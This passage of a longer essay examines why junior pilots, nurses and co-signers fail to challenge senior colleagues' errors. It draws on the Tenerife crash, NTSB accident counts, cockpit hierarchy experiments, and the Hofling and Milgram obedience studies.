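Workload is a better explanation of Meurs's silence. He was reading back a route when the captain released the brakes, so he had to speak, remember a list of numbers and notice what the aircraft was doing at the same time. ALPA's investigators, quoted in the Vietnamese article, said that both pilots, unlike the flight engineer, faced heavy demands on their attention as visibility got worse. That difference would also explain why only Schreuder reacted to the last radio exchange. The exchange was easier to miss because the controller called the other aircraft "Papa Alpha 1736" after earlier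 calling it "Clipper 1736".

The organisational theorist Karl Weick proposed another explanation, which McCreary and colleagues summarise. He argued that people under stress fall back on the habits they learned first. Van Zanten had spent years training pilots in simulators, where the instructor also plays the controller and issues the clearances. If he fell back on those habits, he might have started the take-off without waiting for anyone else's permission. His crew may also have fallen back on an early habit of obeying the captain.

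Weick's idea fits the captain's career, but the recording can't be used to test it. It also has to explain why, 30 seconds before releasing the brakes, the captain agreed that he needed a clearance from the tower and told Meurs to get it. He had not forgotten that somebody else issued clearances, and a simpler explanation is that he mistook one kind of clearance for the other. As an account of the crew's behavior, Weick's theory mostly complements deference, because it offers a reason why stress might make people more deferential.

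### Dialogue that is not in the transcript

Popular versions of the story make deference look more certain by adding words and feelings. In *Video Transcript*, John Nance, a pilot and broadcaster, tells health-care staff that the first officer turned to the captain with wide eyes and said, "Sir, we don't have a takeoff clearance." The cockpit transcript has no "Sir", and Meurs said "ATC clearance".

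The changed word matters because, if Meurs had said that they lacked a take-off clearance, the captain would have known exactly what was missing, and Meurs would have understood a moment later that the route clearance did not supply it. Nance then describes the first officer's "increasing horror" as the captain's hand moves the throttles again. He says that Meurs knew they had no permission and announced "we are at takeoff" because he did not want to correct the captain twice. The transcript doesn't show what Meurs knew or felt. Nance could be right, since people may well find a second correction harder than a first, particularly when the senior person has just said that he already knew.

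Nance also says that the two pilots had never flown together, which is hard to reconcile with the recent check ride, and he gets both KLM's flight number and the number of deaths wrong. In his version, the first officer echoes the captain's "Yes!" to the flight engineer. The published transcript also lacks this detail, but it agrees with ALPA's account, so he may not have invented it.

The embellishment began early. Time's article on the Spanish findings, *A chilling plane crash report*, described the first officer as "flustered" when he made his last radio call and misreported the Dutch law on working hours as a KLM rule. Academic writers have made similar mistakes. McCreary and colleagues call this Meurs's first flight as a co-pilot and state that neither he nor Schreuder challenged the captain's decision, although their own article includes Schreuder's questions. They also cite Weick's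 finding that the first officer softened his requests with questions and qualifications, but his objection at 17:05:41 was neither a question nor qualified.

### How far deference explains the accident

Deference does not explain why the captain took off. He misunderstood his clearance, or ignored the need for one, before anyone had a chance to defer to him. The evidence does not settle whether deference explains Meurs's silence during the take-off, which depends on what Meurs believed. If he thought the route clearance allowed them to go, he had no doubt to suppress, and the second check failed because he did not notice the error. His earlier objection shows that he was willing to correct this captain, at least before the aircraft was moving and when the captain agreed with him. But a pilot with his experience should have known the difference between a route clearance and a take-off clearance,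 and he had just been thinking about one of them.

The case is stronger for Schreuder. He noticed the right problem, said so twice, and gave up after a confident answer from someone who had no better information. Asking the tower would have taken a few seconds, and even a slight doubt justified stopping when the alternative might be a collision. With a less eminent captain, he might have asked a third time or shouted to stop.

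Even so, Schreuder had only about 12 seconds after the captain's answer, and for some of that time it was probably too late to stop. A contributor to the *Tenerife crash* thread claims that someone has shown that stopping when Schreuder spoke would have prevented the collision, but gives no source. The captain had also heard the question and could have checked, and his failure to do so did at least as much damage as Schreuder's not pressing him.

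Tenerife is therefore reasonable evidence that deference can make a check fail in its last few seconds, but weak evidence that the crew knew their captain was wrong and did nothing. If Schreuder deferred, the most likely reason is the one the Spanish investigators gave, that he could not imagine this captain making such a mistake. Encouraging him to be braver might not have helped, because he may have thought his question had been answered.

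## Which errors the second pilot failed to catch

A single recording, like the one from Tenerife, can show how a check failed, but not how often checks fail or which errors get past them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, tried to count such failures in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994).

### How the Board counted errors

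US airlines operating under the rules for larger aircraft had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The National Transportation Safety Board carried out major investigations of 75 and named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in 37. Those 37 became the sample, though one was officially an "incident" rather than an accident. People died in 23 of them.

An error meant something a crew member did wrongly, did inadequately or failed to do. The Board took most errors from its own accident reports and found others by comparing the flight with the airline's manual. For example, one airline required the monitoring pilot to call out any speed more than 10 knots above the intended approach speed. Radar data showed the aircraft flying much faster than that, and the cockpit recording contained no callout, so the Board counted the missing callout as the first officer's error. The Board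 left out errors of attention, memory and reasoning because they seldom leave traces in the wreckage. Four specialists developed the method, but one of them then reviewed all 37 accidents, so nobody knows how closely a second reader's count would have matched.

The 37 accidents involved 302 errors, with a median of seven per accident. Of these, 232 were *primary errors*, which do not depend on anyone else's mistake. The other 70 were *monitoring/challenging errors*, in which someone failed to catch a colleague's primary error. These occurred in 31 of the accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70 and flight engineers made six, which leaves ten for the captains. At least three of those ten come from the 1990 Detroit collision, where the authority gradient was inverted.

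The Board had already named 53 of the 70 uncaught errors as causes of the accidents and another 12 as contributing factors. In 19 accidents, a monitoring/challenging error followed the last primary error that the Board considered a cause. Catching that primary error was often the crew's final chance to avoid the accident.

### Which errors went unchallenged

The Board published how many errors of each type occurred and how many went unchallenged. Dividing the number unchallenged by the total for each type gives a rough failure rate for the second check.

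| Type of primary error | Example | Errors | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Starting a descent too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision | Continuing an unstable approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Navigational | Taking the wrong taxiway | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Communication | Giving the tower the wrong position | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Aircraft handling | Stalling after a rapid climb | 46 | 9 | 20% |
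| Procedural | Leaving out a callout or checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Systems operation | Switching off a warning system | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Resource management | Giving nobody the job of watching the fuel | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| All primary errors | | 232 | 70 | 30% |

These shares are minimums, because crews did not catch all of the other 162 errors. For some of these, the files did not contain enough evidence to show that a colleague had failed to act. When several similar errors happened at almost the same time, the Board linked the colleague's failure to only one of them.

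The entries for one take-off accident show how the counting rules could lower the procedural figure. The first officer twice failed to extend the flaps, the captain twice failed to call for a checklist, and the first officer then answered the flaps item on a checklist incorrectly. Those are five procedural errors, but the only monitoring/challenging error listed with them is the captain's failure to verify the flap position. The gap between 15 percent for procedures and 55 percent for tactical decisions is therefore probably smaller than it looks, though the counting rules are unlikely to explain all of it.

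### Why a failure to act is hard to challenge

Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical decision errors, 44 of them while flying. Twenty-six of those 44 were failures to act, including 16 failures to go around. Nobody challenged 28 of the tactical errors, and 20 of those were failures to act.

The NTSB suggested several reasons why a first officer may find it harder to challenge a captain who should go around (abandon the landing) than one who has forgotten to switch on the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft on radar. The captain cannot dispute that the transponder is off. Before objecting to a landing, the first officer must be sure that the captain's decision is wrong, and the captain may take the objection as a challenge to their authority. A wrong action may also attract attention when it happens, whereas a failure to go around gives the first officer no obvious moment to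 speak. The captain may have many seconds in which to act, and the first officer can keep waiting in the hope that the captain is about to do so.

In one of the accidents, the captain passed up four chances to abandon a landing. The first came when staying on the glide path required descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute, and the second when the ground-proximity warning sounded. The third came as the aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above its reference speed; the usual limit is 20. The last came after touchdown. The first officer did not make the callouts at 1,000 and 500 feet and, according to the Board, failed three times to challenge the approach. By the third time, the first officer would also have had to explain not objecting earlier.

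The Board's totals only weakly support the idea that failures to act are generally harder to catch than wrong actions. Crews left 39 of 123 failures to act unchallenged (32 percent), compared with 31 of 109 wrong actions (28 percent). The distinction also depends partly on wording. If an accident report said that a captain wrongly continued a descent, the Board reworded this as a failure to go around, because the captain had kept to an existing course. Such errors may be hard to catch more because the decision was the captain's than because an action was missing.

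### When the captain was flying

In 30 of the 37 accidents (81 percent), the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Because pilots usually alternate, the expected figure is about half. Captains usually steer the aircraft on the ground, may keep bad-weather flights for themselves, and sometimes take over when a flight starts to go wrong. To check whether these circumstances could explain the difference, the NTSB set aside 22 accidents that involved at least one of them. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains flew half of such flights, chance would produce 13 or more in only about one in 270 samples of 15.

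Even so, the Board wrote that it could not draw any conclusions from the imbalance. The first officer was flying in only seven accidents, and in only two of the reduced group, too few to compare how crews performed in the two arrangements. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA two weeks later, qualified this slightly by saying that the Board could conclude nothing from the finding "alone". It then described a consistent pattern in many of the accidents with the captain flying. In 17 of the 37 accidents, a captain made a poor tactical decision and the first officer did not challenge it.

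Deference would explain the imbalance if first officers are less willing to correct captains than captains are to correct first officers. But captains may also make worse decisions while flying, because handling the aircraft takes up some of their attention. The Board cited a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were at the controls. Captains who are flying may also find it harder to abandon their own plan than to tell a colleague to abandon one.

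Later studies mostly found the same imbalance. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) summarises several of them. In 1999, Jentsch and colleagues examined 221 incident reports and found that the captain was flying in 64 percent. Captains also lost track of the situation and made tactical errors more often when flying than when monitoring. A 2018 review by Beveridge and colleagues found that 16 of 18 studies linked the crew's performance to who was flying. One exception was Boss's 2012 study of 50 major American accidents, which found no association.

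Behrend and Dehais tested 62 airline pilots in a simulator in 2020, on an approach where the tailwind required a go-around under company rules. Only about half of the pilots went around. Rank made no significant difference among the pilots who were flying, but among those monitoring, captains started a go-around significantly more often than first officers. This fits deference by first officers better than it fits overload among captains, although captains also tend to have more experience, which could explain the difference too.

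Becker and Ayton then examined accidents and incidents around the world from 2000 to 2020, after airlines had introduced crew resource management and many had renamed the "pilot not flying". The captain was flying in 71 percent of the 841 events where they could tell who was flying. Among the 204 in which the aircraft was destroyed or damaged beyond repair, the figure was 80 percent, almost the same as the NTSB's. The captain's share rose over the period, and the imbalance appeared in every region they examined.

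They also tested the assumption that captains fly half of all flights. Birds and other animals presumably hit aircraft regardless of who is flying, so these collisions should show how often each pilot normally flies. In 30 such events, the captain was flying in 14 and the first officer in 16. That supports the assumption, but a sample of 30 is too small to rule out that captains fly 60 percent of flights. Even that share would not account for the 80 percent of destroyed aircraft that captains were flying.

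The missing data are a bigger problem, because Becker and Ayton could not tell who was flying in nearly two-thirds of the 2,293 events they started with. If investigators are more likely to record who was flying when it was the captain, the imbalance is exaggerated. They also did not exclude bad-weather flights, although the NTSB had. To check the effect of captains taking over in flight, they reassigned all 107 events in which the controls had passed to the captain or both pilots had used them at once. That still left 490 events with the captain flying and 351 with the first officer.

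The link with poor teamwork is weaker. Becker and Ayton counted a teamwork problem when the official report described one, or when one pilot clearly could have stopped the other's error but did not. Becker, an airline pilot, made this judgement himself when the report did not address it. He found a problem in 730 of 834 events (88 percent), so crews were still failing to catch each other's errors long after the NTSB's study. If deference caused the imbalance, the captain should have been flying more often in the events with poor teamwork than in the others. Overall, the captain was flying in 72 percent of the events with poor teamwork and 68 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was larger among the destroyed aircraft, at 82 percent against 57 percent, but the second figure is based on only 21 events.

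### Silence or inattention?

A monitoring/challenging error can mean that the first officer saw the mistake and said nothing, or that they never saw it. The NTSB said it could not tell these apart in the 37 accidents it studied, so it counted failures of *d* and *c* in the survival formula together. Anyone who cites the 31 accidents as evidence that juniors are afraid to speak is assuming that the first officers saw the mistakes, which the Board could not determine.

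Some entries give more detail, including at least five that describe a challenge that came too late. In one accident, both the first officer and the flight engineer failed to express "timely concern" about how soon the fuel would run out, which suggests that they had noticed the problem. In another, the first officer did challenge the captain as the aircraft approached a stall, but the captain did not respond, and the Board listed the first officer's failure to take control as an error.

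The Board's sample also leaves out most successful checks, because when a first officer catches a dangerous error, there is usually no accident to investigate. Even if first officers caught 99 of every 100 such errors, the accident records would consist mainly of the ones they missed. The finding that monitoring failed in 84 percent of these accidents therefore doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary flying.

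Incident reports are closer to ordinary flying, and many describe simple distraction. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, analysed 200 reports that crews sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1992 and 1996. About three-quarters of the monitoring errors began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend. Crews were often doing other work at the time, such as talking on the radio or reading charts, and in 52 reports they were programming the flight computer. One pilot was so absorbed in the computer that he did not notice the aircraft leaving its altitude.

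Workload doesn't explain all the errors, since in 40 percent of the reports the crew mentioned at most one other task. Some pilots blamed boredom, complacency or too much reliance on the automation. Crews noticed the error themselves in 100 reports, and air traffic controllers noticed it in 84.

The captain was flying in 80 of these incidents and the first officer in 70, a nearly even split that one would expect if pilots lose concentration about equally often whoever is at the controls. However, Sumwalt and colleagues excluded reports about communication problems, including those between the pilots, which probably removed many cases in which someone noticed an error and kept quiet. Their sample therefore can't be used to estimate how common deference is, although it does show that inattention is common.

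Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt looked at another 107 reports, chosen because the crew had been dealing with competing tasks. Monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot made up 69 percent of the tasks that crews neglected. In 35 incidents, the monitoring pilot reported being too busy to catch a colleague's error in time, and in 13 of those the pilot was looking down at paperwork, a computer or something similar. In one incident, a captain was explaining the arrival to a newly hired first officer, who flew 400 feet below their assigned altitude. The captain did not notice that the speed brakes were extended, which slowed the recovery. The senior pilot was monitoring, so deference to rank cannot explain that lapse.

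Watching a colleague is also harder than watching an instrument, because the monitoring pilot cannot fully predict what the other will do next. Because serious errors are rare, pilots are tempted to monitor less when they have other work to do. Dismukes and colleagues reviewed NTSB reports on accidents caused by crew error and concluded that nearly half involved interruption, distraction or preoccupation with a single task. This is the nearest thing to an estimate of how much inattention contributes to accidents, but deference may also have contributed to the same accidents, since a distracted first officer may notice a problem late and then hesitate to mention it.

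Tiredness and inexperience could also affect whether a pilot notices an error and speaks up. The NTSB compared six crews who had been awake for more than 13 hours on average with six who had been awake for about five. The tired crews made 12.2 errors per accident, compared with 8.7 for the others. They also made more monitoring/challenging errors (3.2 compared with 2.3), but that difference was not statistically significant. Of the 32 first officers whose length of service was known, 17 were in their first year in that job at their airline. In seven of 16 accidents, the two pilots were on their first flight together, while the Board estimated that only 3 to 11 percent of flights at four airlines had such pairings. A new first officer flying with an unfamiliar captain may be reluctant to object, and may also not know what that captain normally does.

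Observers on routine flights can see errors that never appear in accident or incident reports. In their paper on monitoring skills, Sumwalt and colleagues cite audits of more than 2,000 airline flights, in which crews failed to detect 64 percent of their unintentional errors. Many of these errors were probably trivial, but monitoring seems to matter more once an error has consequences. In an audit in 2000, better monitoring and cross-checking could have prevented 19 percent of the errors but 69 percent of the unsafe or unwanted situations, such as exceeding an aircraft's limits.

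Inattention is therefore a good explanation for a wrong altitude setting that neither pilot notices, but a less convincing one for a landing at 61 knots above the reference speed with a warning sounding. The first officer may have been overloaded or may have agreed with the captain, but probably did not think the approach was normal.

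## Experiments on deference to a senior person

Accident files seldom show whether a first officer who stayed silent had noticed the captain's error. Experimenters can plant the error, so they know what the junior person had a chance to catch, and they can ask afterwards what that person noticed. They can also change who gives the order, or who else is available to consult, and see whether people behave differently.

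A junior who notices a senior's error may not point it out because they believe the senior knows better, fear what will happen if they object, or are used to doing what a person in that position says. Each reason needs a different remedy. Showing a junior that the captain is no better than they are at reading an altimeter would correct a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't help someone who is afraid of losing their job. Protection from reprisals would help the frightened junior, but not one who obeys without thinking.

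### Belief that the senior knows better

In 1998, Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas tested whether rank alone makes a pilot seem more able. They gave student aviators biographies of two colleagues, identical except that one was labelled "pilot" and the other "copilot". The students rated both on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability. They also rated teaching ability, which the researchers included because it was unrelated to the task. According to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, the students rated the pilot higher on every measure.

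Milanovich and colleagues explain this as *status generalisation*, in which people who see a difference in rank assume a difference in ability, even at unrelated tasks. Captains usually have more experience than first officers, so it is reasonable to expect them to fly better. The teaching result is more worrying because it suggests that juniors may assume a captain is right about things unrelated to rank, such as whether another aircraft has left the runway.

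The students rated imaginary people on paper and didn't have to contradict anyone, so the experiment shows that rank creates the belief, but not how often the belief stops people from challenging someone. Psych Safety adds that a first officer who defers to a captain will be assertive with someone more junior, and takes this as the clearest evidence that deference depends on the situation rather than personality. That seems right, but either belief or fear could explain the difference, since people seldom fear their subordinates.

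### Reluctance to oppose a captain

In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of a captain's presence from the effect of his decision. They recruited 17 student pilots who had almost finished training. Each student looked at 50 pictures of an aircraft's main flight display during an approach and decided alone whether to land or go around. The situations ranged from safe to extremely risky.

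In *Hierarchical Pressure In The Cockpit* (Fabre, Matton, Van der Henst and colleagues, 2020), the experimenter next praised an Air France captain as a great pilot. The captain, who flew the Airbus A380, came in wearing his uniform, introduced himself and shook the student's hand. He told an invented story about landing successfully in strong wind while flying slightly too fast. After he left, the student went through the same situations again as the captain's first officer.

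For each situation, the student made a choice that the captain would not see, learned what the captain had chosen, and then made a final choice that the captain would see. The captain followed a script and chose to land in all but the extremely risky situations, where landing would certainly have caused an accident.

Fabre gives the main results in an article for The Conversation. Working alone, the students chose to land in 57 percent of the moderately risky situations and 34 percent of the highly risky ones. With the captain, landings rose by 19 percent and 15 percent (the article doesn't say whether these are percentage points). In the moderately risky situations, the students took more risk even before they knew what the captain wanted, but in the highly risky ones they did so only after learning that he wanted to land.

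The more authority a student saw in the captain, the further the student moved towards his decision. Ratings of his trustworthiness did not predict the shift; Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* gives a correlation of only 0.109. The students also took longer to oppose the captain than to agree with him. Fabre suggests they may have been afraid to oppose him in the highly risky situations.

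That is plausible, but 17 students are too few to rule out trust. A measured correlation of 0.109 in a sample that size is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Trustworthiness also differs from skill, so a student could think the captain was reckless but still believe he knew what an A380 could do. It is also unclear what the students had to fear, because the captain was a stranger who had left the room and nothing in the procedure gave him power over their careers. They may have felt awkward about contradicting him, or been used to doing what captains want.

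The rise in risk-taking before the students heard the captain's decision is even harder to interpret. Fabre thinks they wanted to impress the captain, but they knew he would not see their first choice. The captain's story may instead have persuaded them that good pilots land in such conditions. Every student also worked alone first and with the captain second, so some may have grown bolder just from seeing the same displays again. Even so, these first choices were not fully independent of the captain.

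The captain also prevented some bad decisions. Students working alone chose to land in 30 percent of the extremely risky situations. When they knew the captain wanted to go around, they insisted on landing in only 8 percent. A first officer who had learned to ignore captains would have lost this benefit.

Psych Safety treats the findings as an upper bound because few real crews pair a trainee with such an eminent captain. That reasoning is fair for status, but a real first officer may also depend on the captain for a job, a pressure the experiment did not include.

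### A captain who does not answer

In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The captain was president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The first officer told him they seemed too low, and the captain did not reply. The design researcher Don Norman writes in *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* that the captain was unconscious and had probably died of a heart attack. But he hardly ever answered callouts, so his silence did not seem strange. The NTSB accepted that the silence alone would probably not have alerted the first officer, but thought the steep descent and high speed should have.

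A new employee would understandably hesitate to take the controls from the company's president. Albright describes milder versions of this problem in Aviation Week's *Being a Better Captain, Part 2*. Strong unions can protect airline first officers from a tyrannical captain, though one bad review may still reach the chief pilot and other captains. In a small company's flight department, the captain may help decide the first officer's pay, bonus or continued employment.

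United Airlines had already simulated an emergency like the one at Cape Cod, in a study that Harper, Kidera and Cullen published in 1971. Captains flying an approach pretended to become incapacitated, without obvious signs such as slumping over the controls. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. According to the NTSB's summary, which Norman quotes, the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers showed "a significant reluctance" to take control.

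Reluctance to take over could explain a quarter at most, though writers sometimes cite the crashes as cases in which a first officer refused to do so. Norman points out that pilots on an approach sit side by side, are busy, and hardly look at each other. Some of the first officers may not have noticed anything until too late, and the range of 30 seconds to four minutes includes both the time they took to notice and the time they took to act. The study is good evidence that a second pilot can fail even when the first offers no resistance, but weaker evidence about why.

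Training seems to help with this emergency. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* cites a 1984 British airline study in which instructors simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations during routine simulator checks. According to the manual, training can virtually eliminate the risk from a physically incapacitated pilot. A first officer can learn to take control after two unanswered callouts. It is probably harder to teach someone to take control from a captain who is awake and says everything is fine.

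### The habit of obeying

A 1974 experiment by Leonard Bickman comes closest to isolating habit. It found that people obeyed a man dressed as a guard more often than a man in civilian clothes, and that this did not depend on whether he was watching them. If they had obeyed only from fear of being caught, they should have obeyed less when he could not see them. Bickman concluded that the uniform probably worked by making the order seem legitimate.

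Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a test of obedience that Charles Hofling and colleagues ran in a real hospital in 1966. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty who had never met him. He asked each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

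Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient received any.

This experiment is closer to co-signing than anything in a cockpit, because the drug could not reach the patient unless the nurse acted. Each nurse could have stopped the order by waiting ten minutes for the signature, but only one withheld the drug. So giving a second person the power to block a decision doesn't ensure that they will use it.

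The nurses in Hofling's study gave varied explanations for their behaviour, although textbooks often present the study as a demonstration of blind obedience. About half of the 21 said that they had not noticed the excessive dose. The rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. The result seems to combine inattention, trust in doctors, fear and habit. The researchers interviewed the nurses within about half an hour, but nurses who had just learned that they nearly gave an overdose may have found it less embarrassing to say that they had missed the label than to admit that they had seen it and been afraid to speak up.

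If the interviews are accurate, roughly ten nurses noticed the overdose and went ahead anyway, while one refused. In the survival formula, noticing (*d*) failed about half the time, and challenging (*c*) failed about nine times in ten among the nurses who noticed. Better labels could have helped more nurses notice the overdose but would not have done much to make them challenge it.

### When nurses refused

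Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work, and nearly all the nurses refused.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Someone using the name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Invented for the experiment | Valium |
| Colleagues | Trial ended if the nurse began to contact one | Nurses could consult them freely |
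| Nurses who went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The cause is harder to identify because Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues all at once. They also worked in a later decade, when nurses may have been readier to question doctors. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, attributes the drop to nurses being able to discuss the order with others. The experiment can't show that, because knowing the drug might have been enough.

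The caller's name is the least likely explanation. A nurse has more reason to trust a doctor she knows, and more reason to worry about annoying him, so a familiar name should have increased obedience, though it could also have made the order easier to verify or to recognise as out of character. The more likely explanations are knowledge of the drug, access to colleagues, or both. Hofling's nurses had the correct limit for Astroten printed on the box, but from that they could learn only that 20 milligrams broke a rule, whereas a nurse who knows Valium can picture what an overdose would do to the patient.

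Later researchers have mostly used simulated emergencies, which are safer and don't require deceiving people at work. Simply Psychology considers a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues the most trustworthy of these on whether people follow a senior's order. A senior doctor, secretly working with the researchers, joined 48 teams who were trying to resuscitate a simulated child and ordered the wrong heart-rhythm drug. Exactly half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the senior doctor behaved more hierarchically. Those are associations, so the doctor's manner may not have caused the difference.

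Violato and colleagues (2022) tested whether juniors would speak up about a senior's own actions. They put 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students beside an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Thirty-eight students, or 64 percent, challenged him directly. The error was very easy to see, so most of the other 21 probably noticed it and held back. The researchers also gave some students more to think about, expecting this to make them quieter, but those students challenged the anaesthetist more often. This is a reason not to assume that every silent junior is overloaded, though one unexpected result doesn't show that being busy makes people bolder.

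### Milgram in the cockpit

In *Towards the Zero Accident Goal*, Tarnow (2000) argued that first officers fail to correct captains for the same reasons that volunteers obeyed the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's 1960s studies. He also argued that up to 20 percent of all aircraft accidents might be prevented if first officers monitored and challenged captains better.

In Milgram's experiments, a volunteer called the "teacher" gave what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner" played by an actor. When a teacher objected, the experimenter replied with a set phrase such as "the experiment requires that you continue". In the best-known version, 65 percent of the teachers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

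A blog post with long excerpts from Tarnow's article, *Strong Authority and the Milgram experiment* (2017), compares the cockpit to Milgram's experiment. The erring captain corresponds to the experimenter, the first officer to the teacher, and everyone aboard to the learner. Tarnow notes that Milgram's teachers often objected hesitantly and gave in after a short reply from the experimenter. Hardly any questioned the experimenter's account of what was happening, and none of the almost one thousand teachers called the police or freed the learner. Tarnow sees the same pattern in first officers who hint at a problem and then let the captain continue.

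The comparison is useful for showing that people can object and still obey. But Milgram's experimenter wanted the shocks to continue, while a captain who is flying too low usually doesn't intend to and may be grateful for the correction. The first officer would also be in any crash, whereas Milgram's teachers were never in danger. Both differences should make objecting easier in a cockpit. However, a first officer can fail by doing nothing, while a teacher had to keep pressing switches.

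It is also unclear which of Milgram's results should apply to a flight deck or an office, so no single percentage can be carried over. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* gives full obedience as 40 percent when the learner was in the same room as the teacher, 47.5 percent when Milgram moved the experiment to an ordinary office building, and 92.5 percent when the teacher was not directly responsible for giving the shock. The last condition is the nearest to co-signing, since somebody else does the harm and the junior only has to go along with it.

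Tarnow based his 20 percent figure on the NTSB's count of 19 accidents in which somebody failed to catch the last error that caused the accident. He divided 19 by the NTSB's 75 major investigations, which gives about 25 percent. Captains were flying in 81 to 87 percent of the accidents, so he reduced the figure to about 20 percent.

The division doesn't support a claim about all 293 accidents, because 19 is only 6.5 percent of 293. The true percentage may be higher, since the accidents without a major investigation probably included some monitoring failures too, but nobody knows how many.

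Tarnow's figure also assumes that a better first officer would have prevented all 19 accidents. Even a check that stopped 73 percent of errors, as in the earlier example with every factor at 0.9, would reduce his 20 percent to 15. Some of the first officers may also have missed the error, since the NTSB could not tell whether they were inattentive or had noticed it and said nothing. Milgram's experiments do little to explain why a pilot who was looking at a chart missed an error.

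The blog post also cites a 2010 NASA study by Dismukes and Berman that suggests how much difference rank might make. Monitoring captains caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations, and monitoring first officers caught 12.1 percent. Captains had no superior in the cockpit to fear but still missed 72 percent. If first officers had done as well as captains, they would have caught about 18 percent of the deviations they missed. Applying that share to Tarnow's estimate reduces it from 20 percent of accidents to about 4 percent.

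This is only a rough guide, because most deviations on ordinary flights are minor and a captain would presumably pay more attention to a serious one. Deference also may not explain the whole gap between the two ranks. A research review described by the Flight Safety Foundation lists workload, relative expertise and status as reasons why performance depends on who is monitoring.

A more basic objection is that many first officers in accidents did speak up. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, found from cockpit recordings of real accidents that crews had raised concerns, and blamed poor listening for the harm that followed. If they are right, some of the failures that Tarnow would prevent by making first officers less obedient happened because captains didn't heed them. His 20 percent is best read as a generous upper limit on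 what better monitoring and challenging could achieve, and obedience accounts for an unknown part of it.

### What a co-signer would probably do

Most co-signers would probably say in advance that they would refuse a decision they thought was wrong. Hofling's team described their scenario to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would not give the drug. This group was mostly students, was at a different hospital and had no impatient doctor on the phone, so it can't be compared directly with the 21 who complied. But when Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults online in 2025 to predict the outcome of Milgram's experiment, the participants also expected far less obedience than he found, and even less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the real figure of 65 percent made no significant difference to what they predicted for themselves. An organisation therefore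 learns little by asking its co-signers whether they would speak up.

The modern simulations are a better starting point. About a third of Violato's students did not challenge a senior's obvious error, and half of Delaloye's teams followed a wrong order. Co-signers who notice a serious error by a senior principal might similarly fail to stop it between a third and a half of the time. If they challenged 64 percent of the errors they noticed, and the other factors in the survival formula stayed at 0.9, about 48 errors in 10,000 decisions would survive, compared with 27 if they challenged 90 percent.

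Those rates come from emergencies, and an office co-signer normally has more time to think. But the errors in the simulations were also unusually clear. Many decisions that need a co-signature, such as whether to approve a merger or release a product, have no clear limit like a printed maximum dose, so the co-signer can more easily assume that the principal knows something they don't. The most likely response to a doubtful decision is probably to ask a question, accept a confident answer and sign.

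People who know the task should be more likely to refuse. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew what too much Valium does, and a finance officer who has seen a similar payment turn out to be fraudulent is in the same position. A co-signer who can only cite a rule is more like the nurses with the box of Astroten.

Having a colleague to consult probably helps too, but it may matter whether the senior person is present. Half of Delaloye's teams followed the order even though they had colleagues around them. The senior doctor was present in that experiment, whereas Rank and Jacobson's caller gave the order by telephone, so the nurses could talk among themselves without him. It may be easier to ask a colleague whether an order looks right when the person who gave it can't hear. No experiment described here tested this directly.

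Deference may also depend on who will take the blame. JoVE cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who refused doctors' orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form himself may have made nurses feel less responsible. A principal who tells a co-signer "don't worry, this is on me" could have the same effect, even if they mean it kindly.

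The effect of depending on the senior person for one's career is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied it. Hofling's nurses believed that refusing a doctor would make their working lives difficult, but Dr Smith could not fire them, and Fabre's captain had no say in the students' pay. A co-signer whose bonus and next promotion depend on the principal has more to lose than those nurses or students, so an estimate that such a co-signer lets through between a third and a half of the errors they notice is more likely to be too low than too high.

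## How doubts are worded, and whether captains listen

People who doubt a senior colleague's decision often hint at a problem or ask a question instead of saying what they think. Linguists call this softened or indirect wording *mitigated speech*. It avoids open contradiction, but the senior person may miss the point or assume the speaker is unsure.

### From command to hint

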